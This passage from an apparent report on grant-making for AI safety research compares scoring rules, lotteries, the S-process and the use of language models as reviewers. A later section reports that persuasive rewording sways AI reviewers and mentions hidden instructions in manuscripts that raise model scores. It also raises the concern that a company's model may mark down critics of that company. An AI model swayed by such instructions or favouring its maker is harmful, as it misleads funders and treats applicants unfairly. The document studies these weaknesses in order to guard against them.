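The panel's judgement will also go out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including one in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which used a stricter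 success rate. The current rate is uncertain because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the strongest systems had reached by this spring.

At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI systems can handle would have roughly tripled in the nearly seven months between AISI opening the Alignment Project's call and the UK government announcing the awards. Over a three-year grant, it would double nine times, a 500-fold increase, if the trend lasted that long.

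Changes in AI models during a project affect experiments more directly than theory. A team that plans to spend its third year testing a model from 2026 may learn little about the systems in use by then. A theorem about debate will still be true, but its assumptions may no longer hold, for example if developers have moved to systems whose reasoning nobody can read. Reviewers should therefore ask which parts of a plan depend on a particular model, and whether the team could switch to another model without starting again.

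Staged funding is a partial answer. The funder pays for a short first stage and releases the rest if the project passes a review. For the debate proposal, it might pay £100,000 for the nine-month search for counterexamples and hold back £350,000. If there is a 60% chance that the search ends the project, the expected cost in thousands of pounds is:

100 + 0.4 × 350 = 240

The funder could then start almost twice as many projects with the same money. The benefit depends on how often the review stops projects that would have succeeded. If it stops a third of them, the funder still gets about 25% more successes than by funding each project in full. If it stops half of them, the funder ends up slightly worse off.

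There is some reason to expect such mistakes, because the risk penalty Azoulay and Greenblatt found was at renewal, and staged funding adds a renewal to every project. Researchers who expect a review may also choose a safe result for the first stage, like those who treat NIH's exploratory grants as preparation for a larger one. Short commitments also make it hard to hire people, as grantees from the 2015 competition told Open Philanthropy.

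Staging also cannot shorten the time it takes to learn whether research matters. After nine months, the funder will know whether the mathematicians found a counterexample, but it will know little more about whether developers will ever use debate. Open Philanthropy accepted the same limit in 2015, when it planned to follow the projects' publications each year but did not expect to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding.

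A funder can avoid some of these drawbacks by staging only part of the grant. It could guarantee the mathematicians' salaries for all three years and hold back the money for experiments until they know which models are worth testing. Before the project starts, both sides should agree in writing on which results would end the planned work. If the team gets one of those results, it could spend the rest of its guaranteed time on a new question, and no one would lose a job for honestly reporting failure.

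## Turning reviews into funding decisions

Once the reviews are in, a funder needs a rule for turning them into awards, and different rules can pick different winners from the same scores. Suppose a funder can afford only one of three proposals. Three reviewers have scored each of them from 1 to 10, where 10 is best:

- a new test for deception in language models: 7, 7, 7
- a mathematical theory of how AI systems could stay open to correction: 10, 4, 4
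- a study of who should be liable for harm done by AI agents: 9, 8, 3

| Rule | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Deception test | Its mean is 7, against 6.7 for the liability study and 6 for the theory |
| Highest median | Liability study | Its middle score is 8 |
| Consensus after discussion | Probably the deception test | Nobody objects to it |
| Champion rule | Theory | It has the only 10 |
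| Officer's choice | Theory or liability study, if the officer likes bold ideas | Each has at least one strong supporter |
| Partial lottery | Any of the three, with equal chances | All three reach a minimum mean of 6 |

### Averages and how far to trust them

The mean uses every score and leaves little room for favouritism, but it can make a tiny difference look meaningful. The liability study loses by a third of a point, and would have tied if its harshest reviewer had given it a 4 instead of a 3. When scores are this widely spread, chance in who reviews a proposal typically shifts the mean of three scores by about 1.6 points.

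The median is less sensitive to one extreme score. That helps if the reviewer who gave the 3 misread the proposal, but not if that reviewer was the only one to notice a fatal flaw.

The Swiss National Science Foundation has introduced a method called Bayesian ranking, which keeps track of the uncertainty. It treats each score as a sum:

score = average for the call + quality of the proposal + generosity of the reviewer + chance

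Nobody can observe the last three parts directly, so software finds which combinations of them fit the scores. It then ranks the proposals under each plausible combination. A proposal might come fourth in one ranking and fifteenth in another, so each proposal gets an expected rank and a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank.

If there is money for ten proposals, the funder draws a line at the expected rank of the tenth-best one. A proposal with a rank range of 2 to 6 wins a grant, and one with a range of 22 to 38 does not. A proposal with a range of 7 to 16 goes into a lottery because its range crosses the line. The funder decides how cautious to be by choosing how likely each range should be to contain the true rank. Ranges with a 95% chance of containing it would send many more proposals to the lottery than narrower ones.

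Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking as an alternative to consensus*, asked whether this method could replace panel meetings. They used 1,006 proposals from 2015 and 2019 to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, a European Union programme that funds the training of young researchers. The proposals covered life sciences, mathematics, and social sciences and humanities. At least three experts had scored each one for scientific excellence (50% of the total), impact (30%) and implementation (20%), then met to agree on a consensus score from 0 to 100, which determined the official ranking.

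The researchers gave the software only the scores from before the meetings. Its decisions matched the official ones for 80% to 94% of the proposals in each panel, but mostly because both methods rejected nearly everything. The picture is different for the 70 proposals that the panels put on their main funding lists. Adding up the published counts, the Bayesian ranking would have treated them as follows:

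| Bayesian ranking's decision | Proposals the panels chose to fund |
|---|---|
| Fund | 20 |
| Enter in the lottery | 16 |
| Reject | 34 |

It would also have funded 28 proposals that the panels rejected.

If the panel meetings had only summed up the experts' scores, nearly all the consensus scores should have fallen within the range that the software predicted. Between 27% and 72% did, depending on the panel and year. The panels also gave weak proposals lower scores, and strong proposals higher scores, than the software predicted.

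In one case, three experts gave a proposal scores of about 58, 92 and 85, a pattern much like the 9, 8 and 3 in the liability study, and the meeting gave it 38. Heyard and colleagues looked into the case and found that someone at the meeting had pointed out missing supporting documents, a problem that could not have been detected by any formula based on the scores.

Panels don't always have such good reasons for departing from the scores, and discussion can increase agreement within a panel without increasing its agreement with another panel. The European study had no separate measure of quality, so it can't show whether the panels or the software chose better. Experts may take less care over a score when they know a meeting will replace it. Heyard and colleagues concluded that the early scores were not useful for predicting the final decisions, and suggested using them only to remove the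 weakest proposals, so that panels could spend more time on the rest.

### Leaving the choice to an officer

A funder can also let a programme officer decide after reading the reviews. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied this practice at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, where programme directors read outside reviews but don't have to follow the ranking. Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them. As a result, the agency funded more uncertain and creative ideas.

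An officer with these preferences would probably pass over the deception test and choose the theory or the liability study. That would offset some of reviewers' usual caution, but the chosen projects wouldn't necessarily turn out better. ARPA-E's directors are also technical specialists whose job is to build a programme in their field, so the results may not apply to a generalist at a foundation.

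Officers can consider factors that rankings leave out. If the funder already supports two tests for deception, a third may add little even if it has the best mean score. An officer can also phone the applicants and ask about the objection behind a reviewer's score of 3.

When officers can choose a proposal over one with a higher score, one person's friendships or pet theories may decide who gets the money. The funder can ask officers to explain each such choice in writing and have someone else read the explanations. It would then at least know how often its officers overrule the reviewers and whether the same few applicants keep benefiting.

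### Champions and golden tickets

Under a champion rule, strong support from one reviewer is enough. Dario Amodei's support apparently had the same effect in the first round of the 2015 competition, without a formal rule.

The simplest version funds any proposal that gets a top score from anyone, but this includes proposals that got the score by mistake. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly giving an ordinary proposal a 10. With three reviewers, about 14% of ordinary proposals would be funded this way (1 − 0.95³), and with ten reviewers about 40%. Adding reviewers therefore makes this rule worse, even though it makes a mean score more reliable. Reviewers who know the rule can also get anything they like funded by giving it a 10.

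A "golden ticket" solves part of the problem because it is scarce. Each reviewer gets one ticket per round and can use it to fund a proposal, whatever the other reviewers think. A reviewer who has read 20 proposals has to decide which one to use it on. The theory's supporter would have to choose it over the liability study, which they may have given a 9.

The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given reviewers such tickets in Villum Experiment, a programme for unconventional research in which reviewers don't see the applicants' names. The US National Science Foundation has also tried the idea. These trials show that the rule is practical, but there is little evidence on whether projects funded by ticket achieve more than those funded by score.

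Hiding applicants' names would protect less against favoritism in a field as small as AI safety, so a funder should bar reviewers from using a ticket to fund a friend or recent co-author. It should also limit the number of tickets. If nine panel members each had one and there were only ten grants, tickets could decide all but one of the grants.

### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the S stands for "simulation") is a champion rule in which reviewers express their support in dollars. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder. Most of the money goes to organisations rather than single research projects, but the method could work for either.

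1. Tallinn chooses the evaluators, or "recommenders".
2. A separate group of trusted people, called speculators, screens the applications and approves early grants for the promising ones. An early grant guarantees the applicant a place in the round.
3. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant. The curve gives the value of the next dollar to that applicant, which falls as the applicant receives more.
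4. The evaluators meet several times to discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators. They express how much he values letting each one direct another dollar.
6. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software goes round the evaluators in turn. At each turn it takes a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 round, and gives it to whichever applicant that evaluator now values most.
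7. Tallinn reviews the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose one evaluator has $100,000 to divide between two applicants, a laboratory and a policy institute. The evaluator values the laboratory's first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. The institute's first dollar is valued at 6, and the value falls to zero at $200,000.

The first $40,000 all goes to the laboratory, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 6. After that, the software divides the money so that the next dollar is worth the same in both places. If *x* is the laboratory's total in thousands of dollars, the money runs out when

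10 − 0.1*x* = 6 − 0.03(100 − *x*)

This gives *x* ≈ 54, so the laboratory gets about $54,000 and the institute about $46,000.

A second evaluator now joins, who also has $100,000 and wants to fund only the institute. The two take turns making grants. A grant from either one moves the applicant down both evaluators' curves, so the second evaluator's grants make the institute's next dollar worth less to the first evaluator too.

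| | Laboratory | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator alone | $54,000 | $46,000 |
| First evaluator, with the second taking part | $77,000 | $23,000 |
| Second evaluator | $0 | $100,000 |

The first evaluator's grant to the institute has halved, although her opinion of it hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the $23,000 might conclude that she had a low opinion of the institute.

### The 2025 round

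The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six were in a main track, three in a track on freedom and three in a track on fairness, but all could recommend money for any eligible applicant. They recommended $34.33 million in total, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. About $29 million of that went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

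The software also included an artificial evaluator, the "synthetic mean recommender", whose curves were an average of everyone else's. It directed about a tenth of the money. The recommendations for three organisations show how much the sources could differ:

| Source of the recommendation | MIRI | SecureDNA | FAR AI | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | $46,000 | $1,423,000 | $63,000 | $14.97 million |
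| Freedom track | $1,561,000 | $77,000 | $10,000 | $13.99 million |
| Fairness track | $0 | $0 | $170,000 | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean | $0 | $0 | $676,000 | $3.58 million |

FAR AI, which does research on AI safety, got most of its money from the synthetic mean. Like the deception test, it may have had wide support but few people who ranked it first. MIRI and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, each depended on one track.

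The main track gave MIRI $46,000, while the freedom track gave it $1,561,000. The gap may partly reflect sharp disagreement about MIRI's work, but there are other explanations. Once the freedom track had put in a large sum, MIRI needed less from anyone else. Two of the six evaluators in the main track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were also leaders of MIRI. If the fund applied the conflict rule it had used in 2021, neither could direct money to it. Separating these effects would require the evaluators' original curves, not just the sums per track.

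The total also overstates the cash MIRI was guaranteed. About $1.39 million of its $1.61 million was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as MIRI raised money from other donors. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the software, because the outside money would add to the effect of the grant.

A year earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed a total of only $54,000 in recommended funding for MIRI from all sources. The fund had less money to give that year and a partly different group of evaluators. An organisation that relies on this process therefore can't count on a similar sum each time.

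The 2024 announcement says the system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund and doesn't represent the group's average opinion. Evaluators who object to a grant can have the fund note their objection publicly. Two did so that year over a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute. The freedom track had recommended the full amount, and the grant went ahead despite the objections.

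### Criticism of the S-process and changes since 2021

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was an evaluator in the 2021 round and published a long critique afterwards. He thought his colleagues had acted in good faith, but that the method had several faults.

One was that it rewarded applicants for asking for more. In 2021 an evaluator described each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between them bent. The line was straight unless the evaluator changed it. In the earlier example with a single evaluator, suppose the laboratory persuades her that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000. Its first dollar still has a value of 10, but the value now falls half as fast:

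10 − 0.05*x* = 6 − 0.03(100 − *x*)

The laboratory's grant rises from $54,000 to $87,500, although its work is no better. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't do so nearly enough.

He also pointed out that one enthusiast could fund something the rest of the group considered harmful. The lowest possible value was zero, so the software treated "not very useful" and "actively dangerous" much the same. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, since a project that speeds up dangerous capabilities can do harm that a good project elsewhere won't undo. He suggested letting evaluators enter negative values that everyone could see.

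If two evaluators liked the same organisation, each could also gain by withholding support so that the other would fund it, leaving more money for their own favourites. Mowshowitz proposed first funding the projects that most evaluators would support, then dividing the rest of the money between individual evaluators. He did not think anyone had exploited the rules, but the process relied on evaluators choosing not to.

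Finally, evaluators had too little time. They relied on reputations and what they already knew, which favoured insiders, and they did little investigation of some six- and seven-figure grants.

Some of this has changed. The synthetic mean gives some weight to broad support, and the speculators now screen applications before the main round. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process is otherwise the same. His experience as an evaluator in 2026 was mixed. The software was better and included AI tools, but he and his colleagues still faced more than 200 applications after the screening. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows about nine minutes per application if none of that time goes to meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time.

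In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find enough worthy applications, but by 2025 there were more than the fund could support, as he explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. The ranking of applicants and any faults in the curves matter much more when money is scarce than when it is plentiful and the main question is whether an applicant is good enough.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators. It expected to announce the main round's results in September and the others by the end of November. By early October it did not appear to have published the main results, so it is too soon to say whether the larger number of applications changed who received funding.

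*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform that Habryka has meanwhile started, based on the same ideas. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two funders with equal budgets want to give a project up to $100,000 and $150,000 respectively, each pays $50,000 towards the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. This makes it harder to gain by waiting for someone else to pay, although a funder could still pretend to be less interested.

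The platform is also meant to save time. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund must at least skim every application in a round, according to a comment under *Lightcone Commons*, while those on the new platform can stick to subjects they know. That should lead to better-informed reviews, but an application in an unpopular subject may get no serious reader.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. This pays for work that was often rushed, but also gives them a reason to recommend grants that funders will like. Nobody can veto a grant, so the platform has the same weakness as the S-process when one person backs a harmful project. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations, worth about $15–25 million, by 23 October 2026.

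### Drawing lots near the cut-off line

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide the clear cases and the funder chooses at random among the close ones. Suppose a panel has 101 full proposals and money for 60, as AISI did. It funds the 50 strongest and rejects the 21 weakest. The funder then draws the last ten at random from the remaining 30, so each of those has a one-in-three chance.

The main argument for the draw is that the scores contain little information about these 30 proposals. If the proposals are similar in quality, the average score might have a reliability of only 0.1 within the group. In the same kind of bell-curve model as in earlier sections, ranking them by score would find about 4.6 of the ten best and a random draw would find 3.3 on average, so the draw loses roughly one of the ten best. In return, the panel doesn't have to discuss all 30 again, which would take 90 hours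 of members' time if nine members spent 20 minutes on each.

If reviewers share a bias, for example against very novel ideas or unknown applicants, ranking may find fewer than 4.6 and the lottery may do as well or better. Reviewers also can't favour a friend in a random draw. Since winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck, a funder can later compare them to see what its grants achieved.

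Opponents of a lottery can reply that one more good project in ten is worth 90 hours of work, particularly when grants average £450,000. They can also say that a funder spending public money owes applicants a reason for its choice. A lottery doesn't remove bias from the earlier stages, because the same reviewers decide who gets into the draw. It might also encourage weak applicants to apply, though a strict minimum standard should limit that.

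When proposals span several subjects, a draw can also leave one subject with no funding. If six of the 30 proposals are in law and economics, there is about a 7% chance that none of them wins. The draw could also pick several proposals for nearly the same experiment. A funder can avoid the first problem by holding separate draws for different subjects, and the second by removing near-duplicates once one of them has won.

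Several funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand puts every proposal that reviewers consider fundable into a draw for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. The Swiss foundation draws lots only among proposals that its Bayesian ranking can't separate from the funding line. The British Academy has drawn lots for its small research grants since 2022 and has reported a more diverse group of applicants, although this could have other causes.

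Most of the evidence is about whether researchers accept lotteries. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants, and fewer than half replied. Of those who did, 63% supported the draw and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted lotteries for other types of grant. Past winners were more favourable than losers. Most respondents also said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, as one would expect, since they still had to write a proposal good enough to enter the draw.

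### Putting the lottery first

A lottery saves applicants' time only if the funder holds it before they write full proposals. A German foundation that supports new ideas in university teaching has tried this. Researchers enter the lottery with a short application. Only those drawn write a full proposal, which reviewers then judge in the usual way.

Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) compared the new procedure with the foundation's earlier one. They estimated that the total cost of applying and reviewing had fallen by about two-thirds, and women made up a larger share of both applicants and winners. But the foundation did not assign people to the two procedures at random, and other things may have changed between the calls. The savings also wouldn't be worthwhile if the new procedure selected worse projects, and comparing costs can't show whether it did.

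Holding a lottery before any review would be risky for an AI safety call like the Alignment Project. Suppose 800 people each spend half an hour entering, and the 101 who win the draw each spend 116 hours on a full proposal. The total would be about 12,100 hours, compared with 19,700 in the earlier estimate for AISI's two-stage process. But the draw would put only about eight of the best 60 proposals on the shortlist, while a moderately accurate short form would put about 25 there. If three-quarters of the applications were unpromising, as the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund found, about 76 of the 101 proposals that reached full review would be unpromising too. The panel could still reject them, but it would have few good proposals left to fund.

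A compromise is to read the short applications quickly, remove the clearly unsuitable ones and then draw lots. If that cut 800 applications to 200 without losing any of the best 60, a draw for 101 places would include about 30 of those 60. In practice, a quick reading would lose some of the best. A funder that can tell good short applications from bad ones may do better by ranking them. Drawing lots this early makes most sense when most applicants are good and nobody can tell from a page of text who is best.

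## Using language models to review proposals

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do some of the reading that makes grant review slow. A funder could use them to check eligibility, match proposals to reviewers, help reviewers write or check their reports, or score proposals. The risk differs greatly between these tasks. For example, a model's score is harder to check than its eligibility decision, because staff can quickly confirm that an applicant broke a page limit but have no correct score to compare with the model's.

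### What funders allow

Funders seem most comfortable using language models for administrative work, which would include eligibility checks. The careers website Academic Jobs reports that in June 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, and the charity Wellcome accepted generative AI for processing applications, as long as people made the final funding decisions. This account is second-hand, but it fits UKRI's plan to use automation to help halve grant processing times by 2031.

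*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) notes that some funders already use AI to help choose reviewers. A program that looks for people who write about the applicant's subject will often find the applicant's collaborators, so staff still have to check for conflicts of interest.

The rules for reviewers are stricter. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and the agency repeated the ban in 2025. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) lets reviewers use AI to polish or translate a report and to search for information on a topic. They may not use it to summarise a proposal or judge any part of it, even if the model runs on their own computer. Wellcome's *Use of Generative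 Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* also bars reviewers from putting applications into generative AI tools.

Such bans are hard to enforce. Sandström and Thelwall note that reviewers often use language models even when told not to. In September 2026 the complaints committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said it had good reason to suspect that reviewers had used AI to write reviews, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*.

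A funder that forbids reviewers to use language models can still use them itself. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses language models to pick out weak biomedical proposals. Two experts read these quickly, and the foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if both agree that it is weak. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews needed.

AI rejected half of the proposals submitted to a British call for cybersecurity research before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected, and ten days later CRANE, the network apparently behind the call, promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

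UKRI is starting with a trial on past applications, comparing AI's conclusions with the decisions people made. The Estonian Research Council is also considering a test, though its head says it has decided nothing yet. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, asks in ERR News' *Prorector* how a rejected applicant could challenge a decision influenced by AI, since a human expert, unlike a model, is personally responsible for an assessment.

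### Protecting confidential ideas

NIH bans reviewers from using generative AI largely to protect confidentiality. In its notice, quoted in AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023), NIH warns that nobody can guarantee where AI tools send or store data. This could matter a great deal in AI safety. For example, if a proposal described an unpublished way to break a company's model, a reviewer who pasted it into that company's chatbot would send the idea to the company before the applicants had decided whether to disclose it.

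A funder can avoid this by running a model on a closed system. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had to work on a UKRI system that was cut off from the internet and on which only UKRI's technical staff could install software. They therefore used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose small and medium-sized ones because the largest need expensive equipment. Their results may understate what the strongest models could do, although Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier evidence that medium-sized models are nearly as good as larger ones at academic evaluation.

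### How closely models match reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. The models read each application's vision and approach sections, along with the published criteria. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. It scored each proposal ten times, with slightly different instructions each time, and the researchers averaged the scores.

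They then compared the model's ranking with human rankings. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Model and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |
| Model and one panel member | 0.14 |

The model agreed with a reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did. It agreed much less with panel members, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more with each other. For 57% to 61% of pairs of proposals, the model would choose the one that reviewers preferred on average.

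The model's scores were also higher and closer together than the reviewers'. In one engineering call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The model's averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder could use scores like these to rank proposals but not to apply a fixed pass mark.

Sandström and Thelwall ran a smaller test on 142 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council from 1994, taken from the data in which Wennerås and Wold had found bias. Six open-weight models scored the research question, the method and the applicant's competence. On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts'. The best result, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it read only titles and summaries.

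The correlation between panels was 0.62, but only 26 proposals had gone to two panels, and single reviewers would probably have agreed less. Overall, the models did about as well with titles and summaries as with full proposals. Sandström and Thelwall concluded that the models' scores were guesses based on patterns, not evaluations in any meaningful sense.

### Why agreement is a weak test

When reviewers agree little with each other, even a perfect judge would seem to do badly when compared with just one of them. If the correlation between two reviewers is *r*, a judge who always knew the average score that an unlimited number of reviewers would give would have a correlation of only √*r* with a single reviewer. In the UKRI study *r* was 0.24, so the limit is about 0.49. Dividing the model's correlation with a single reviewer, 0.19, by this limit gives an estimated correlation of 0.39 with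 the average of unlimited reviewers, compared with 0.49 for a human reviewer.

Even if a model's scores closely matched reviewers' scores, they might not be good judgments, because the model could have learned reviewers' shared preference for polished writing or fashionable topics. In the Swedish data, a model that reproduced the scores perfectly would also reproduce the advantage given to men and to applicants with ties to the committee. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before giving the proposals to the models, so some of the disagreement with reviewers may reflect less bias in the models' scores.

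Even a weak correlation may be enough for some purposes. Suppose a language model with a correlation of 0.39 read 800 AI safety applications. In a bell-curve model like those in earlier sections, rejecting the lowest-scoring half would lose about 13 of the best 60. Rejecting only the lowest tenth would lose about one, and having experts check those rejections, as "la Caixa" does, might save it.

These estimates assume that the model's errors are random. If a model tends to underrate one kind of theory, it will do so in every application it reads, whereas a human reviewer with the same bias reads only a few.

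### Drafts for experts to correct

A model can also prepare a first evaluation and leave the judgement to a person. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a foundation that funds nonprofit projects, not research. The system splits the foundation's eight criteria into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. For each check, the model reads only the relevant parts of the application and records a score and the evidence for it. The software combines the scores and evidence into a draft review, and an expert can trace each statement to its source and correct it.

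Varapaev and colleagues tested SAGE on 35 applications, using a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when scores agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they match exactly. Kappa was 0.29 between SAGE's scores and those in the 105 original reviews, which were written without sight of SAGE's output. With so few applications, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.07 and 0.49. SAGE's scores were also too high, by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

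The foundation's reviewers then read SAGE's drafts and assessed the applications again. This time kappa was 0.58, but Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the reviewers. Because the reviewers had seen only SAGE's drafts, such influence could also help to explain why SAGE beat a simpler system, which reached only 0.33.

The reviewers' comments supported 51% of the 1,584 claims in the drafts, disputed 19% and did not address the rest. These figures are rough because a language model helped match claims with comments. Typical problems included mistakes with budget figures and too much credit for good intentions. If an expert has to correct about one claim in five, a draft may not save time, and the study did not measure how long reviewers took.

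It is safer to show reviewers the model's comments only after they have written their own. The ICLR conference does this, and Sandström and Thelwall report that 27% of the reviewers who accepted the feedback then changed their reviews.

### How wording changes a model's score

Applicants can use language models too, and a reviewing model's score may depend on how applicants present their work. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 papers submitted to ICLR. Two language models rewrote the papers in stronger or more cautious terms, with instructions not to change the methods or findings. Five models then reviewed the 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals, on a ten-point scale.

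| What the rewriting changed | Stronger version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |

Presenting the evidence strongly rather than cautiously changed a paper's chance of scoring 6 or more by 13 percentage points. Telling the reviewing models to be strict and not to reward presentation lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but didn't consistently reduce the effect of wording. The rewriting models could reorganise text and tables, so they may also have changed some content. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would be harder to sway.

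These were finished papers. A proposal has little evidence to emphasise, so claims about novelty and scope might matter more. If models treat proposals the same way, they would penalise applicants for being frank about their assumptions and how the project might fail, which AI safety funders should encourage.

No one appears to have published an equivalent test on proposals. The closest work may be a 2026 study by Thorne and colleagues, in which models commented on six research proposals. Thelwall and colleagues report that the comments included useful suggestions but were not good enough to replace human reviewers.

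### Applications written with AI

AI also makes it easier to apply, which can increase the number of applications a funder receives. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) warned that some researchers were straining the agency's review system by submitting large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher and does not treat text "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. Wellcome asks applicants to declare their use of AI, with some exceptions.

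UKRI says some of its calls attract very high numbers of applications, and Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the increased competition partly to AI and partly to tighter research budgets. Few reliable figures separate the two causes, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in applications comes from AI.

Limiting the number of applications per person would do little for an AI safety funder that is overwhelmed by hundreds of newcomers applying once each. The funder also can't assume that an applicant who writes fluently understands the subject, as the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund found. UKRI plans to interview some applicants for higher-risk awards, and applicants will find it harder to pass an interview using text they didn't write. A small funder could call each shortlisted applicant for 15 minutes and ask which result would change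 their plan.

### Risks specific to AI safety

AI safety funders have additional reasons for caution, but most of them are untested.

| Concern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model favours familiar approaches | Apparently untested on proposals |
| A company's model marks down proposals that criticise the company | Apparently untested |
| A model rewards confident wording | Tested on papers, not on proposals |
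| Hidden instructions in the text raise the score | Tested on papers, according to Li and colleagues |

A model learns from existing text, which contains far more about testing chatbots than about a new mathematical theory of corrigibility. It may therefore give the theory a low score only because the theory resembles little of its training text. Thelwall and colleagues think human experts might be more open to emerging problems. Human panels can also put new subjects at a disadvantage. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) argues that when funders prefer projects that already have data and measures, poorly studied subjects remain neglected.

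A model's developer may also have an interest in the result. Thelwall and colleagues warn that commercial models can reflect the priorities of the companies that make them, but did not test this. Running a model on a closed system doesn't solve the problem, because the model may still come from a company, as Gemma comes from Google. A funder that doesn't let a company's employees score research that could harm the company should be equally careful with the company's model. It could use models from several competing developers and check whether their scores differ when a proposal names one of those developers.

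### A trial a funder could run

A funder with a few hundred past applications could test a model without affecting anyone's chances:

1. Check that the terms on which people applied allow the trial, and put the applications on a closed system.
2. Choose the model, instructions and measures of success in advance. The model's training should have ended before the winners became public, so that it can't know who won.
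3. Remove names and decisions, then have the model score every application several times, including the rejected ones.
4. Compare its scores with each reviewer's first score, and with how well the reviewers agreed with each other.
5. Score altered copies of some proposals, with more cautious wording or a different company's name.
6. Pick 20 applications that the model rated much higher than the reviewers did, 20 that it rated much lower and 20 on which they agreed. Ask new experts to assess all 60 without seeing any earlier scores.
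7. Compare both sets of scores with what the funded projects achieved.

The new experts' assessments may be the most useful part, because they could show whether the model noticed a flaw the reviewers missed or misunderstood an unusual idea. The comparison with results will take much longer.

The trial should include the short first applications if possible, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If the true correlation were 0.2, a sample of 101 full proposals, the size of AISI's shortlist, would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.4. A sample of 800 would narrow it to about 0.13 to 0.27. A funder interested only in removing weak applications could also count how many eventual winners the model had placed in the bottom tenth.

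Past applications can't show how people will write once they know a model will read their proposals. Moora and Thelwall's team both warn that applicants may start writing for the model. A funder that uses a model should therefore keep sending a random sample of the applications it rejects to human reviewers, and stop using the model if the reviewers find too many good ones.

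## Checking afterwards whether the right proposals were funded

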